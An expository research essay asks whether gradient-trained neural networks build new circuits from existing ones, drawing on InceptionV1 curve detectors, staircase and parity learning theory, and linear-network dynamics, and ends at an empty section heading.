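# Do neural networks build new circuits from existing ones? Reuse in gradient-based training and the effect of built-in parts

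## The claim and the terms it needs

A neural network learns through many small changes to the numbers inside it. Researchers who study trained networks disagree about whether these changes mostly extend the circuits a network already has or mostly build new ones beside them.

An image network that already has neurons which respond to curves could learn to recognise circles in different ways. Training could produce a new neuron that takes its input from the curve neurons and responds when suitable curves lie around a ring. It could also produce a circle detector built directly from edges and patches of light, without using the curve neurons. The two resulting networks might score equally well on a test with circles, so accuracy alone cannot show whether a network reuses its curve neurons.

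Whether networks build new mechanisms from old ones matters to anyone who wants to influence how a network develops. If they usually do, installing a part with a known function might shape the mechanisms that form around it. If they don't, the part may go unused.

### Networks, training and circuits

A network consists of layers of units called neurons. In a typical image network, each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by a set of numbers (its weights), adds up the products and replaces a negative total with zero. The neurons' outputs for a given input are their activations. The weights start out random, and their starting values are the network's initialisation.

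Training requires a loss *L*, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a set of examples. Gradient descent works out, for every weight *w*, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and then moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

The learning rate *η* sets the size of the step. The rule is local because it depends on the slope of the loss at the current weights, not on a mechanism that would be finished thousands of steps later. Most arguments about reuse start from this fact.

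Researchers often save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, so they can later examine what the network contained at a given moment. Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model on new data or a new objective. Teaching circles to the curve network is one example. Fine-tuning also includes reinforcement learning, which uses a reward score instead of correct answers.

Most language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, a transformer's attention heads assign a weight to each earlier position and copy information from those positions in proportion to the weights. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the token that followed it will come next.

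A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, usually as a direction in its activations (a particular combination of neuron values). *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) uses a stricter definition, under which a feature cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors. The looser definition is enough for studying reuse, because a later mechanism can use a part that isn't the smallest possible unit. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. A component can be a neuron, an attention head, a layer or a feature.

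### Curves and circles in a real network

The circle example has a counterpart in InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on labelled photographs from ImageNet. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) traced the weights between its neurons and found that many of these weights made sense. They made three claims, which they called speculative: features are the basic units of networks, weights connect features into circuits, and similar features and circuits form in different networks.

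Their best-studied case is a family of neurons that respond to curved boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each neuron responds to a different orientation, and together they cover all 360 degrees. They take input from cruder curve detectors in an earlier layer. The weights from an early detector to a later one of the same orientation form a five-by-five grid, and the positive weights trace the curve. The later neuron therefore responds most when early detectors fire for a matching tangent at each point along the curve. Early detectors for the opposite orientation suppress it through negative weights.

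In later layers, the circle detectors take their input from these curve detectors, and dog-head detectors take theirs from detectors for eyes, snout and fur. Parts also serve several purposes. The essay *Deep learning as program synthesis* describes how the same edge detectors in this network contribute to recognizing wheels, faces and buildings.

There is good evidence that the curve neurons detect curves. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments for it, including tests on synthetic images and on rotated photographs. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) then built curve neurons by hand that approximated the learned ones across a range of radii and orientations. So people can, at least in this case, write a working part for a vision network.

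But the wiring of the trained InceptionV1 doesn't show which circuits formed first. Although its circle detectors draw on curve detectors in an earlier layer, both layers started from random weights and trained together. The wiring would look the same whether the curve detectors formed first or the two developed together, each adjusting to the other.

### Three claims and two rivals

The claim that networks build on what they already have can mean any of three things, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

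Amplification is the claim that training strengthens parts that already partly do the job. The curve network may contain a neuron that happens to respond a little more to rings than to other shapes, and training would then raise the relevant weights until the response is reliable.

Composition is the claim that training assembles new circuits from existing ones. For example, a network with curve detectors could form a circle detector by learning weights that combine their outputs. No neuron has to respond to circles beforehand, and the curve detectors still detect curves.

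Steering is the claim that a guaranteed component changes which circuit training builds. A guaranteed component is a part whose function is fixed or known in advance. Someone may have built it by hand, verified what it does, frozen its weights during training, clamped its output to a chosen value, or supplied it as part of the architecture. Steering is a stronger claim than composition because it concerns the difference between a training run with the component and one without it. A network without installed curve detectors might learn its own and combine them in exactly the same way. Composition would then hold in both runs, but the installed detectors would not have changed which circuit was built.

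The simplest rival is fresh construction, in which training builds the mechanism it needs from scratch, even when usable parts are close by. The other rival is convergence, in which the data and the task determine the mechanism, and training reaches it whatever the network starts with. Convergence is compatible with composition, but it implies that steering has little effect. *Zoom In* gives convergence some support. It reports curve detectors in four architectures (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50), and some low-level features also appeared in models trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. Olah and colleagues called this evidence anecdotal.

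Path dependence is the degree to which the final network depends on the order in which training produced its parts. Convergence implies little path dependence.

| View | Prediction for the circle network | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Amplification | A weak response to circles exists before the circle training and grows | No such response in the earlier checkpoints |
| Composition | Circle neurons take their input from the curve neurons that were already there | Circle recognition survives the loss of those neurons |
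| Steering | Runs with and without an installed curve part end with different circle circuits | The same circuit in both runs, or an installed part that nothing uses |
| Fresh construction | The circle circuit consists of new components, and existing curve detectors do not speed up learning | Faster learning with curve detectors, and a circuit that fails without them |
| Convergence | Different starting points lead to the same circuit | Lasting differences between circuits at equal accuracy |

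Each view could be right about different networks or tasks, and a single training run could amplify some existing parts and build others from scratch.

### What would count as reuse

Reuse means that a later circuit depends causally on a component that existed, and did a similar job, before that circuit formed. If training overwrites a curve neuron until it responds to something unrelated, that doesn't count as reuse. Training has recycled some weights, but the neuron's old function has contributed nothing to the new circuit.

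To show reuse, a researcher has to establish that the part existed first. Checkpoints saved during training make this possible, but a researcher can easily conclude that a part exists before it does. A common tool is the probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's activations to test whether they carry some information. Olah (2023) points out in *Interpretability Dreams* that a probe will find a "dog detector" in a layer that contains only detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, because together they predict a dog very well. Similarly, a probe could seem to find a circle feature in a network that has only curve detectors. To establish what a component does, a researcher needs to look at how the network computes its activation and how later neurons use it.

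The later circuit must also depend on the part. Researchers can test this by ablation, which means disabling a component, for instance by setting its output to zero or to its average value, and checking what the network can no longer do. Activation patching is a more selective test. A researcher runs the network on a picture with a circle and on one without, then copies the activations of the curve neurons from the first run into the second. If the circle neuron now fires, the curve activations helped cause its response.

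Both methods work less well on neurons that represent several features. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, so disabling it removes all three signals at once. If a later circuit then performs worse, it is hard to tell which feature that circuit was using.

Finally, changing the part must change the result. To test this, a researcher removes or alters the curve detectors before the circle circuit forms, trains the network on circles, and compares the outcome with an undisturbed run. Ablation in the finished network cannot replace this test, because it shows what the circle circuit uses now, not whether the curve detectors affected how it formed. If the altered network learns circles later but ends with the same circuit, the part affected the speed of learning but not the circuit that training converged on. If the circuit has a different form, that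 is evidence that the part also steered which circuit formed.

### Where the claims come from

The idea that training needs intermediate steps is older than *Zoom In*. In *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues asked when a trained network might learn to run its own search procedure. They observed that a local method such as gradient descent can reach an algorithm only along a path on which performance improves more or less steadily. A mechanism that doesn't improve performance until much of it is in place is therefore hard to reach, however good it would be once complete. Olah later speculated that complex circuits may need simpler ones as stepping stones, and that a map of which circuits depend on which others might explain how networks learn.

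In 2021, people on alignment forums discussed amplification in connection with the lottery ticket hypothesis. A lottery ticket is a subnetwork of an untrained network that can match the whole network's performance when trained alone. A popular, stronger reading of the hypothesis held that a random network already contains a subnetwork that is decent at the task, and that training reinforces it. *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* disputed this reading, arguing that a random network could plausibly have neurons that detect edges, but not a reliable dog detector. On this view, amplification may explain the simplest parts of a trained network but not the complicated ones.

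Pope (2022), in *Hypothesis: gradient descent prefers general circuits*, tried to explain "grokking", in which a small network first memorises its training examples in modular arithmetic and only much later begins to answer new ones correctly. He suggested that shallow circuits, each good for a few examples, merge step by step into more general ones. Rohin Shah replied in the comments that this is probably how most neural networks work, but that here the general mechanism more likely arises from scratch, since a task this abstract may have no useful solutions between memorisation and the true rule. His position implies that whether networks build general circuits from existing ones depends on whether the task has useful partial solutions.

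Shah proposed that if training had already found the rule and was only increasing the network's confidence in it, a much higher learning rate from that moment should speed up the change by a similar factor. Pope tested this by raising the rate after 1,000 steps. The network converged sooner with a fiftyfold increase but did not converge at all with a tenfold increase, and he concluded that something stranger than either account was going on. Shah counted the results against his own explanation. Neither of them had examined the circuits directly.

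*The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape* (2023) argues that once a network has a strategy that works reasonably well, refining it is easier than replacing it with another, even a simpler one. The post predicts networks full of shallow circuits that work in parallel, each adding a little to the answer. This prediction is compatible with composition but does not require it, because two circuits can contribute to the same output without either depending on the other.

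Academic papers have since taken up parts of this account. *Easing Optimization Paths* (2025) describes gradient descent as reinforcing useful circuits and pruning others, and uses this idea to design a curriculum, an order of training data that helps useful sub-circuits form first. This method influences training through the data rather than through an installed part.

Steering has the least research behind it. Hubinger and colleagues came close to the idea when they suggested that a system with a hand-coded search procedure would have less need to learn one. *Hacking the Transformer Prior*, a short forum post that reports no results, addresses it more directly. It compares a network to a programmer who works better with a good library of small functions. It proposes writing such functions by hand, including induction heads, and initialising a small fraction of a language model with them.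 The rest of the model would start random, and researchers would study how training uses the written functions and whether it changes them.

The claim rests on two arguments. First, more of the useful circuits that training can reach should pass through a part that already works than through the same amount of random wiring. Second, gradient descent moves in small steps, so it should find circuits near that part sooner than distant ones. Supporters have made this case only informally, and nobody appears to have stated it as a theorem. There is not yet an estimate of how often training would use an installed part, or of how large a network must be before the part no longer matters.

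## Why known parts are cheaper to combine than whole circuits are to find

Suppose a network can solve a task with two circuits, each of which needs ten correct weights and lowers the loss on its own. *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape* compares this pair with a single circuit that lowers the loss only when twenty weights are all correct. The post argues that training is more likely to find the pair, because guessing twenty values at once is exponentially harder than guessing ten values twice.

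If each weight has only two possible settings, a circuit of ten weights has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, so searching for two such circuits one at a time takes at most 2 × 1,024 = 2,048 tries. Searching for both at once means searching twenty weights together, which have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, or 512 times as many. For four circuits of ten weights, it is at most 4,096 tries one at a time and about 1.1 trillion all at once.

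The search is shorter because the loss drops when the first circuit is complete, so the searcher can keep those ten weights while working on the others. If the loss stayed flat until all twenty weights were right, the searcher couldn't tell that the first ten were correct, and the search would again take up to 1,048,576 tries.

But gradient descent doesn't try combinations blindly. If each of the twenty weights lowered the loss a little by itself, training could set them all in parallel. The post also acknowledges that counting weights is not enough, because the shape of the loss around a solution affects how easily training finds it.

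The post's experiment supports a modest version of the argument. Its images combined a handwritten digit with a pattern that carried the same label, so a network could classify an image from either. The network learned both at comparable rates. A second circuit can be worth learning even after the first. If two circuits each identify the answer in 90% of cases and guess in the rest, and they guess independently of each other, then both guess in only 1% of cases. But the digit and pattern circuits run in parallel, and the post mentions only as a possibility that later circuits might build on them.

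### A task with steps and a task without

A series of mathematical papers replaces the blind guessing with gradient training, on a task simple enough to analyse. Each example is a list of 100 inputs, and each input is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The correct output depends on only four of them, and the network has to discover which. Call them x₁ to x₄, although they could sit anywhere in the list. One possible target is their product:

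y = x₁x₂x₃x₄

This is a parity function: y is +1 when an even number of the four inputs are −1, and −1 otherwise. Because so few of the inputs matter, researchers call the task sparse parity. Another possible target adds three smaller terms:

y = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄

This is a staircase function, in which each term extends the previous one by a single input.

The four inputs of the lone product can't be found one at a time, because the product of any three or fewer inputs matches the correct output in exactly half of all cases. The search has to test sets of four, and there are 3,921,225 of them. In the staircase, x₁ alone correlates with the output, so testing the 100 inputs one at a time reveals it. The next round multiplies x₁ by each of the 99 remaining inputs, and only x₁x₂ correlates. Two more rounds, with 98 and 97 candidates, find x₃ and x₄, for a total of 100 + 99 + 98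 + 97 = 394 tests.

In *The staircase property*, Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021) trained the same five-layer network on a staircase target and on a single product of ten inputs. Both targets depended on only ten of the 30 inputs. On the staircase, the network's error fell almost to zero, and it learned the terms with the fewest inputs first. On the single product, it made no real progress.

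### How one term makes the next visible

When the target is only the product of four inputs, the four relevant weights grow slowly at first because the slope of the loss for each one depends on the other three. In a neuron with weights w₁, w₂ and so on for the inputs, and a smooth curve in place of the cut-off at zero, the slope for w₁ is roughly proportional to w₂w₃w₄. With 100 inputs, the random starting weights have a size of about 0.1, so the slope has a size of about 0.1³ = 0.001. Each of the four weights would grow quickly if the other three were already large, but they all start small.

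In the staircase, the term x₁ gives w₁ a slope of about 1 from the start, so w₁ grows quickly. The term x₁x₂ gives w₂ a slope proportional to w₁, so w₂'s slope rises from about 0.1 to about 1 as w₁ grows. The term x₁x₂x₃ gives w₃ a slope proportional to w₁w₂, so each weight increases the slope for the next one as it grows.

A slope of 0.001 would still be usable if training could measure it exactly. But training estimates slopes from random examples, and the errors shift the weights erratically. *SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) sketches the effect of these errors. Here, *d* is the number of inputs, *k* is the number of inputs in the product, *T* is the number of training steps and *s* is the step size.

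- The random pushes add up to about *s*√*T*, which must stay below the size of the starting weights, 1/√*d*.
- The real signal has to accumulate, which requires *sT* to reach about *d*^(*k*/2 − 1).

Both conditions can hold only if *T* is at least about *d*^(*k* − 1). For four inputs among 100, that means on the order of a million steps, compared with on the order of a hundred for the staircase. These figures leave out constant and logarithmic factors, so they show how the number of steps grows but can't be used to predict the length of a particular run.

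### Measuring the missing steps

Few tasks form a perfect staircase, so Abbe and colleagues define the leap of a target to deal with gaps. They write the target as a sum of products, put the products in some order, and count how many inputs each product adds that haven't already appeared. The leap is the largest of these counts, using whichever order makes it smallest.

The staircase has leap 1 and the lone product has leap 4. The target x₁ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ has leap 3, because after learning x₁ the network must find the other three inputs at once. The target x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ has leap 1 even though it contains no products of two or three inputs, because the network can learn which four inputs matter from the single-input terms.

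The conjecture is that the number of training steps grows as *d*^(*L* − 1) for a leap *L* of 2 or more, and in proportion to *d* for a leap of 1. It covers fully connected networks whose random starting weights favour no direction, trained with a fresh example at each step, and it allows for rare exceptions. The proof covers only two-layer networks with normally distributed inputs and targets in which each product contains the previous one. It also uses a modified training procedure that trains one layer after the other and caps the weights.

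Ordinary training seems to follow the same pattern. In one such run with 100 inputs, the target had terms of 1, 5, 9 and 14 inputs. The loss fell in stages separated by long plateaus, and each drop came when the network had found the next group of inputs.

*The merged-staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2022) proves a stronger theorem for leap 1. It covers very wide two-layer networks with ±1 inputs and a number of training examples proportional to *d*. Such a network can learn a target only if the target has leap 1, and it can learn almost all leap-1 targets. The exceptions are targets with too much symmetry, such as x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₄. Swapping x₁ with x₂ and x₃ with x₄ leaves this target unchanged, so training keeps the weights for x₁ and x₂ equal, and the network never learns to pair x₃ with x₁ rather than x₂.

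The comparison between two small circuits and one large one has a close counterpart here. Take a product of six inputs and add a halfway term, or a full staircase:

| Target | Examples needed by a trained network | Examples needed with fixed features |
|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | about *d*⁵ | at least about *d*⁶ |
| x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | about *d*² | at least about *d*⁶ |
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + … + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | about *d* | at least about *d*⁶ |

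With 100 inputs, the halfway term cuts the number of examples needed by a factor of about a million. Methods that only learn how to weight a fixed set of features need the same number of examples in every row, so the benefit comes from features that change during training. *Sliding down the stairs* (2024) links these results to older findings that two-layer networks first behave like linear models and that convolutional networks learn functions of increasing complexity.

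How much of this is reuse depends on the network. In a two-layer network, a neuron that already responds to x₁ acquires a weight for x₂. The earlier learning causes the later learning, but no new circuit takes its input from an older one. The theorem in the 2021 paper by Abbe and colleagues comes closer to composition. It uses deep networks whose neurons square their total input. Since every input is +1 or −1, (x₁ + x₂)² = 2 + 2x₁x₂, so squaring the sum produces the product x₁x₂. A later neuron can add x₃ to this feature and square the sum to obtain x₁x₂x₃ in the same way.

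Such a network provably learns, in polynomial time and from polynomially many examples, any target in which each larger term is matched by another that uses all but one of its inputs, provided the coefficients are neither too large nor too small. However, the procedure trains one neuron at a time, layer by layer, and holds all the others fixed. Later neurons therefore always have finished features to build on, which makes composition much more likely than it would be if all the layers changed together.

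### When half a circuit is worth nothing

When the target is a single product of inputs, its parts don't lower the loss by themselves. With four relevant inputs, training is slow but possible. If the relevant inputs can be any subset of the list, *the subset parity learning problem much more than you wanted* explains why the difficulty grows exponentially with the length of the list. A list of *n* inputs has 2ⁿ subsets, and the parities of any two different subsets are uncorrelated, even if the subsets differ by a single input. A guess that is almost right therefore lowers the loss no more than one that is entirely wrong. The gradient towards the true answer is exponentially small, and the noise from random examples hides it.

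Each example of a parity gives a linear equation in arithmetic modulo 2, so Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving such equations, can recover the subset from about 2*n* examples, where *n* is the number of inputs. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) contrasts this small number with strong empirical evidence that gradient methods fail as *n* grows.

A small network can compute parity with a simple circuit that combines two inputs, then combines the result with a third, and so on. The circuit repeats the same simple part, but the first copy doesn't lower the loss until the last is in place. So training can't necessarily assemble a solution just because it is modular. Shah relied on the same point in replying to Pope about modular arithmetic.

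The post on subset parity overstates its case in claiming that gradient training fails on this problem whatever the architecture and starting weights. The argument holds for learners that receive only noisy averages over many examples, but Abbe and colleagues note that networks with an irregular design can learn parities by imitating the matrix calculation that solves the parity equations. They exclude such designs from their own results by requiring random starting weights without built-in structure. Nobody would build a practical network that way, but the example shows that structure built in before training can, in principle, let a network learn a solution that ordinary networks never find.

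### Supplying the missing steps through the data

A curriculum offers a less artificial remedy, because a partial circuit already lowers the loss on its easier tasks.

*Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) proves how much this can matter. The task resembles a chain of lookups. For example, a prompt might state that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday, then ask what day John plays. The model must already know that quarterback is a football position, because the prompt doesn't include that fact. In the mathematical version, the model starts from one of *N* items and applies *k* pairs of rearrangements. The prompt supplies one rearrangement in each pair, and the model has to learn the other, which is hidden but stays the same in every example.

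A transformer with log₂ *k* + 1 layers can represent the whole chain of *k* pairs, so a chain of eight pairs needs four layers. In Wang and colleagues' construction, the first layer handles single pairs, the second joins them into blocks of two, and the third joins those into blocks of four. But if every training example shows a full-length chain, a learner that relies on noisy averages needs either exponentially many examples or exponentially more computation as *k* grows.

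When training includes shorter chains, gradient descent learns the task with a number of examples polynomial in *N* and *k*. The examples can progress from chains of one pair to two, four and so on, or training can mix all these lengths from the start. The data therefore don't have to be presented in order, as long as they contain tasks that reward the intermediate results. Likewise, all the terms of the staircase are present throughout training, and the network still learns them in sequence.

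*Easing Optimization Paths* describes a small experiment in which the effect is visible inside the network. A one-layer transformer had to add the first five numbers in a sequence of twelve, modulo 4. One copy, trained only on this task with 2,048 examples, memorised them and failed on new sequences. Another copy first trained for 3,000 passes through the data on an easier version, which used only zeros and ones and a sum modulo 2. After 7,000 more passes on the harder task, it answered new sequences correctly.

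In a very small version of the model, the researchers could plot what the attention layer had learned. After the easy task, the layer sorted sequences into six groups, one for each possible total from 0 to 5, although the task only required knowing whether the total was odd or even. After the harder task, it sorted them into sixteen groups, one for each total from 0 to 15. This looks like an adding circuit that training extended to larger numbers.

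The experiment doesn't show what the network reused in the second stage. The easy task also teaches it which five positions matter, and that alone might have been enough to prevent memorisation. Comparing this curriculum with one whose first stage teaches the relevant positions without addition could separate the two explanations. Disabling the adding circuit between the stages would test its role more directly.

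### What one more part in the library changes

A curriculum encourages the network to build useful parts, whereas a guaranteed component is present before training begins. A counting argument gives little reason to expect training to use that component just because it is available.

If a library has 50 parts plus one guaranteed component, and a circuit is any ordered choice of four parts with repeats allowed, there are 51⁴ = 6,765,201 possible circuits. Of these, 50⁴ = 6,250,000 leave out the guaranteed component, so 515,201, or about 7.6%, include it. Every other part appears in the same number of circuits. If training amounted to picking a circuit at random, the result would leave out the guaranteed component more than nine times in ten. With 5,000 other parts instead of 50, the component's share would fall to about 0.08%.

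A bias towards the component must therefore come from its usefulness or from how easily training can reach it.

The four-input task gives a rough estimate of how much a built-in part could help. Suppose someone installs a neuron that outputs x₁x₂, and the search treats it as a 101st input. On the staircase, the search shrinks from 394 tests to about 300. On the lone product, the search now has to find the right set of three among 166,650 possible sets, about 24 times fewer than before. By the rule for slopes given earlier, the signal for each of the three relevant weights would start at about 0.01 instead of 0.001.

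This is an extrapolation, because the theorems assume networks without installed parts. If it holds, an installed part saves little work on tasks that training can already solve step by step, and much more on tasks where the intermediate steps don't reduce the loss. But the part helps only if the solution needs it. Adding a neuron that outputs x₅x₆, which the lone product doesn't need, would increase the number of candidate inputs from 100 to 101 and the number of four-input sets to search from 3,921,225 to 4,082,925.

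## Why gradients strengthen parts that already half work

An installed part has no advantage over any other part when we count possible circuits, so any advantage must come from how gradient descent updates the weights. In the task with four relevant inputs, the slope for each weight was proportional to the product of the other three. Likewise, in any chain of multiplied weights, the slope for each weight is proportional to the product of the others.

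Suppose a signal passes through three links with weights *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃, so that the output is *a*₁*a*₂*a*₃. The output should be 1, and the loss is half the squared error:

*L* = ½(1 − *a*₁*a*₂*a*₃)²

Let *e* = 1 − *a*₁*a*₂*a*₃ stand for the remaining error. Gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps, then changes the first link at the rate

d*a*₁/d*t* = *e* · *a*₂*a*₃

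If the other two links each have a weight of 0.1, the first link's weight changes about a hundredth as fast as it would if both were 1 and the error were the same. If either is 0, it doesn't change at all. So a link learns quickly only if the rest of its chain already works. In the circle network, the weight from a curve neuron to a circle neuron gets a strong gradient only if the curve neuron responds to curves and later layers respond to the circle neuron.

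Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) derived this rule in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* for deep linear networks, whose neurons add up their weighted inputs with no cut-off at zero. Each layer's update is the error multiplied by the weights of all the other layers. From suitable starting weights, such a network splits into separate chains, one for each pattern that connects inputs to outputs. Within a chain, the difference between the squares of any two links' weights stays constant during training, so links that start equal stay equal and a single number can describe them all.

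### Two paths to the same output

In this invented example, two three-link paths carry the same useful signal, and training must make their outputs add up to 1. In the circle network, one path might run through the curve neurons and the other directly from the edge detectors. Every link starts at 0.2 in the stronger path and 0.1 in the weaker one. Multiplying the links gives outputs of 0.2³ = 0.008 and 0.1³ = 0.001, so the stronger path starts with 89% of the total.

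Let *a* be the weight of each link in the stronger path and *b* the weight of each link in the weaker one. The error is now *e* = 1 − *a*³ − *b*³, and the links change at the rates

d*a*/d*t* = *e* · *a*²  and  d*b*/d*t* = *e* · *b*²

Therefore, 1/*a* and 1/*b* both fall at the rate *e*, so the difference between them stays at its starting value, 10 − 5 = 5. Training ends when *a*³ + *b*³ = 1, and the only values that also satisfy 1/*b* − 1/*a* = 5 are *a* ≈ 0.998 and *b* ≈ 0.167. At that point, the stronger path produces 99.5% of the output.

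With two links in each path, the rates are *e* · *a* and *e* · *b*. Both paths grow by the same percentage at every moment, so *a* stays twice as large as *b*. The outputs are *a*² and *b*², so their shares stay at 80% and 20%.

The difference comes from how fast each path's output grows relative to its size. For a three-link path, this relative rate is 3*ea*, which at the start is about 60% per unit of time for the stronger path and 30% for the weaker one. For a two-link path, it is 2*e*, regardless of the weights. A stronger path therefore keeps the same proportional lead over a weaker one when both have two trained links, and increases that lead when both have three or more.

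Suppose someone fixes one link of the weaker three-link path at 1 and leaves the other two at 0.1. This path now grows like a two-link path, at about 200% per unit of time, while its rival grows at 60%. If *s* is the error accumulated over time, each free link is *b* = 0.1 · exp(*s*) and each of the rival's links is *a* = 1/(5 − *s*). When the two outputs add up to 1, at *s* ≈ 2.28, the path with the fixed link supplies 95% of the total.

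This comparison slightly overstates the fixed link's advantage, because the link also raises the path's starting output to 0.010, above the rival's 0.008. But the path still wins when its starting output is lower than the rival's. The table shows some variants, all against a rival with three trained links that start at 0.2.

| Weaker path | Share at the start | Share at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Three trained links, all from 0.1 | 11% | 0.5% |
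| One link fixed at 1, two trained from 0.1 | 56% | 95% |
| One link fixed at 1, two trained from 0.08 | 44% | 94% |
| One link trained from 1, two trained from 0.1 | 56% | 96% |
| One link fixed at 0.1, two trained from 0.1 | 11% | 0.2% |

The path ends with less than half of the output only if the free links start below about 0.017. At about 0.017, the path's starting output is 28 times smaller than the rival's.

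The link helps because it already passes the signal on at full strength. Freezing it matters little. A link that starts at 1 and can change does just as well (training raises it to about 1.3), while a link frozen at 0.1 makes the path even weaker than before. The signal in this example is also assumed to be useful. A strong link would not help if it carried something unrelated to the target.

### Strong links and waiting times

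When all the weights are near zero, a network of several layers sits close to a saddle, a point where the loss is level but some route leads down from it. The loss then stays almost flat for a while before it drops sharply. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, worked out how long this first plateau lasts if *r* layers start with small weights of size *ε* and the others start with weights of ordinary size:

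- For *r* = 1, the time doesn't depend on *ε*.
- For *r* = 2, it grows with the logarithm of 1/*ε*.
- For *r* of 3 or more, it grows as (1/*ε*)^(*r* − 2).

If *ε* is 0.01, the corresponding factors are about 5 for two weak layers, 100 for three and 10,000 for four, ignoring constants. The total number of layers affects only the constants. Strengthening one of three weak layers therefore greatly shortens the wait, much as the fixed link does in the example.

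This is the closest published result to the fixed-link case, but it concerns whole layers rather than rival paths. In networks with a single output, Rawal and DeWeese find that several hidden features of the target emerge together in the first escape, in proportions that the target and the data determine in advance. So their theory supports the claim that strong parts shorten the wait, but not the claim that a path with a strong part crowds out the others. The theory also requires the target to correlate with the individual inputs, so it doesn't cover a target that is only the product *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃*x*₄, which has no such correlation.

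Earlier training can supply strong links too. Saxe and colleagues first trained a five-layer linear network to reproduce images of handwritten digits and then trained it to classify them. This network learned faster than one that started from small random weights, even counting the time spent on the first stage. Their theory predicts this benefit only if the main directions in which the images vary are also the ones the classification task uses.

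Networks that started from random orthogonal matrices, which pass on every signal at full strength, had learning times indistinguishable from those of pretrained networks. Faster learning after pretraining is therefore weak evidence of reuse. A pretrained network may learn a new task quickly because its features are useful, or merely because its layers transmit signals well.

### What decides which part grows first

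Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely (2019), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, studied a simple model in which several quantities each have their own chain and target value. The chains start equal, and those with larger targets grow faster. They call learning incremental if one chain has almost reached its target before another has moved much.

With two links per chain, learning in clear stages requires exponentially small starting weights. With three or more, polynomially small ones are enough. For example, suppose the targets are 1.1 and 1, and the first chain must reach 90% of its target before the second reaches 10%. By the bounds that Gissin and colleagues prove, two-link chains need starting weights no larger than about 0.00001, while 0.0046 is small enough for three-link chains and 0.056 for four-link chains. Learning in stages is therefore much more plausible in deep networks than in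 shallow ones.

The slower chain in this model still grows later, unless the data allow several solutions and the chains that grew first already fit the data. The two-path example is an extreme case because either path could fit the data alone.

The targets set the order in Gissin and colleagues' model, whereas the starting weights set it in the two-path example. According to Zhang, Saxe and Latham's *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (2025), both can happen in real architectures. They describe training as moving from one saddle to the next, with the network behaving at each stage as if it had one or a few more units than before. A unit can be a neuron, an image filter or an attention head.

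In two-layer linear networks, the data determine which direction grows first, and all the units turn towards it together. In networks with quadratic units, including a simplified form of attention, the starting weights determine which unit grows first. This fits the two-path example. A linear unit multiplies two trained weights, which preserves a head start but doesn't increase it, while a quadratic unit multiplies three, which does increase it. By this reasoning, a head start should matter more for an attention head than for a neuron in a two-layer linear network, although Zhang and colleagues didn't test installed parts.

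Their account of the full course of training is partly heuristic and covers two-layer models in detail. For deep ReLU networks, which set negative values to zero, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026) analysed the escape from the first saddle in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*. They found that the best escape route has one dominant direction in the deeper layers. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) listed proving that deeper networks move from saddle to saddle throughout training as an open problem.

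### How the optimiser changes the contest

The two-path example is much simpler than a real network. Its paths carry identical signals and share no neurons, and its neurons have no cut-off at zero. Saxe and colleagues found that their linear theory matched a network with curved activation functions quite well on one task, but they expected it to become inaccurate once the weights grew large enough for the curvature to matter.

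The choice of optimiser may matter even more. Language models usually train with Adam or a related method, which divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. In an idealised version, every link grows at the same speed, however small its gradient. The two three-link paths then end with link weights of about 0.84 and 0.74. The stronger path's share falls from 89% to 59%, whereas gradient flow raises it to 99.5%. Fixing one link of the weaker path at 1 raises that path's final share only from 41% to 49%. Real Adam doesn't equalise the speeds perfectly, but the calculation suggests that a strong chain's advantage depends heavily on the optimiser.

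An experiment on image classifiers provides similar evidence. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, trained a nine-layer network on small photographs, multiplying its random starting weights by factors between 0.1 and 2.5. With ordinary gradient descent on random batches of 128 images and a low learning rate, every version fitted the training images almost perfectly, but accuracy on new images was 85.0% with the smallest starting weights and 58.6% with the largest. Training for 5,000 passes through the data left this gap almost unchanged.

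With Adam, the gap due to starting scale was only 4.3 percentage points. The gap disappeared when Das and colleagues used well-tuned ordinary gradient descent with a higher learning rate, momentum and weight decay, which continually shrinks all the weights. Accuracy also rose to 94.2%.

These results concern the overall size of the starting weights, not which part the network ends up using. The final weights can stop depending on that size but still depend on which part started ahead. In the two-path example, a little weight decay under gradient flow shrinks the weaker three-link path to zero. The final weights then no longer show how large the links were at the start, but they still show which path was ahead.

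### Training that stays close to its starting point

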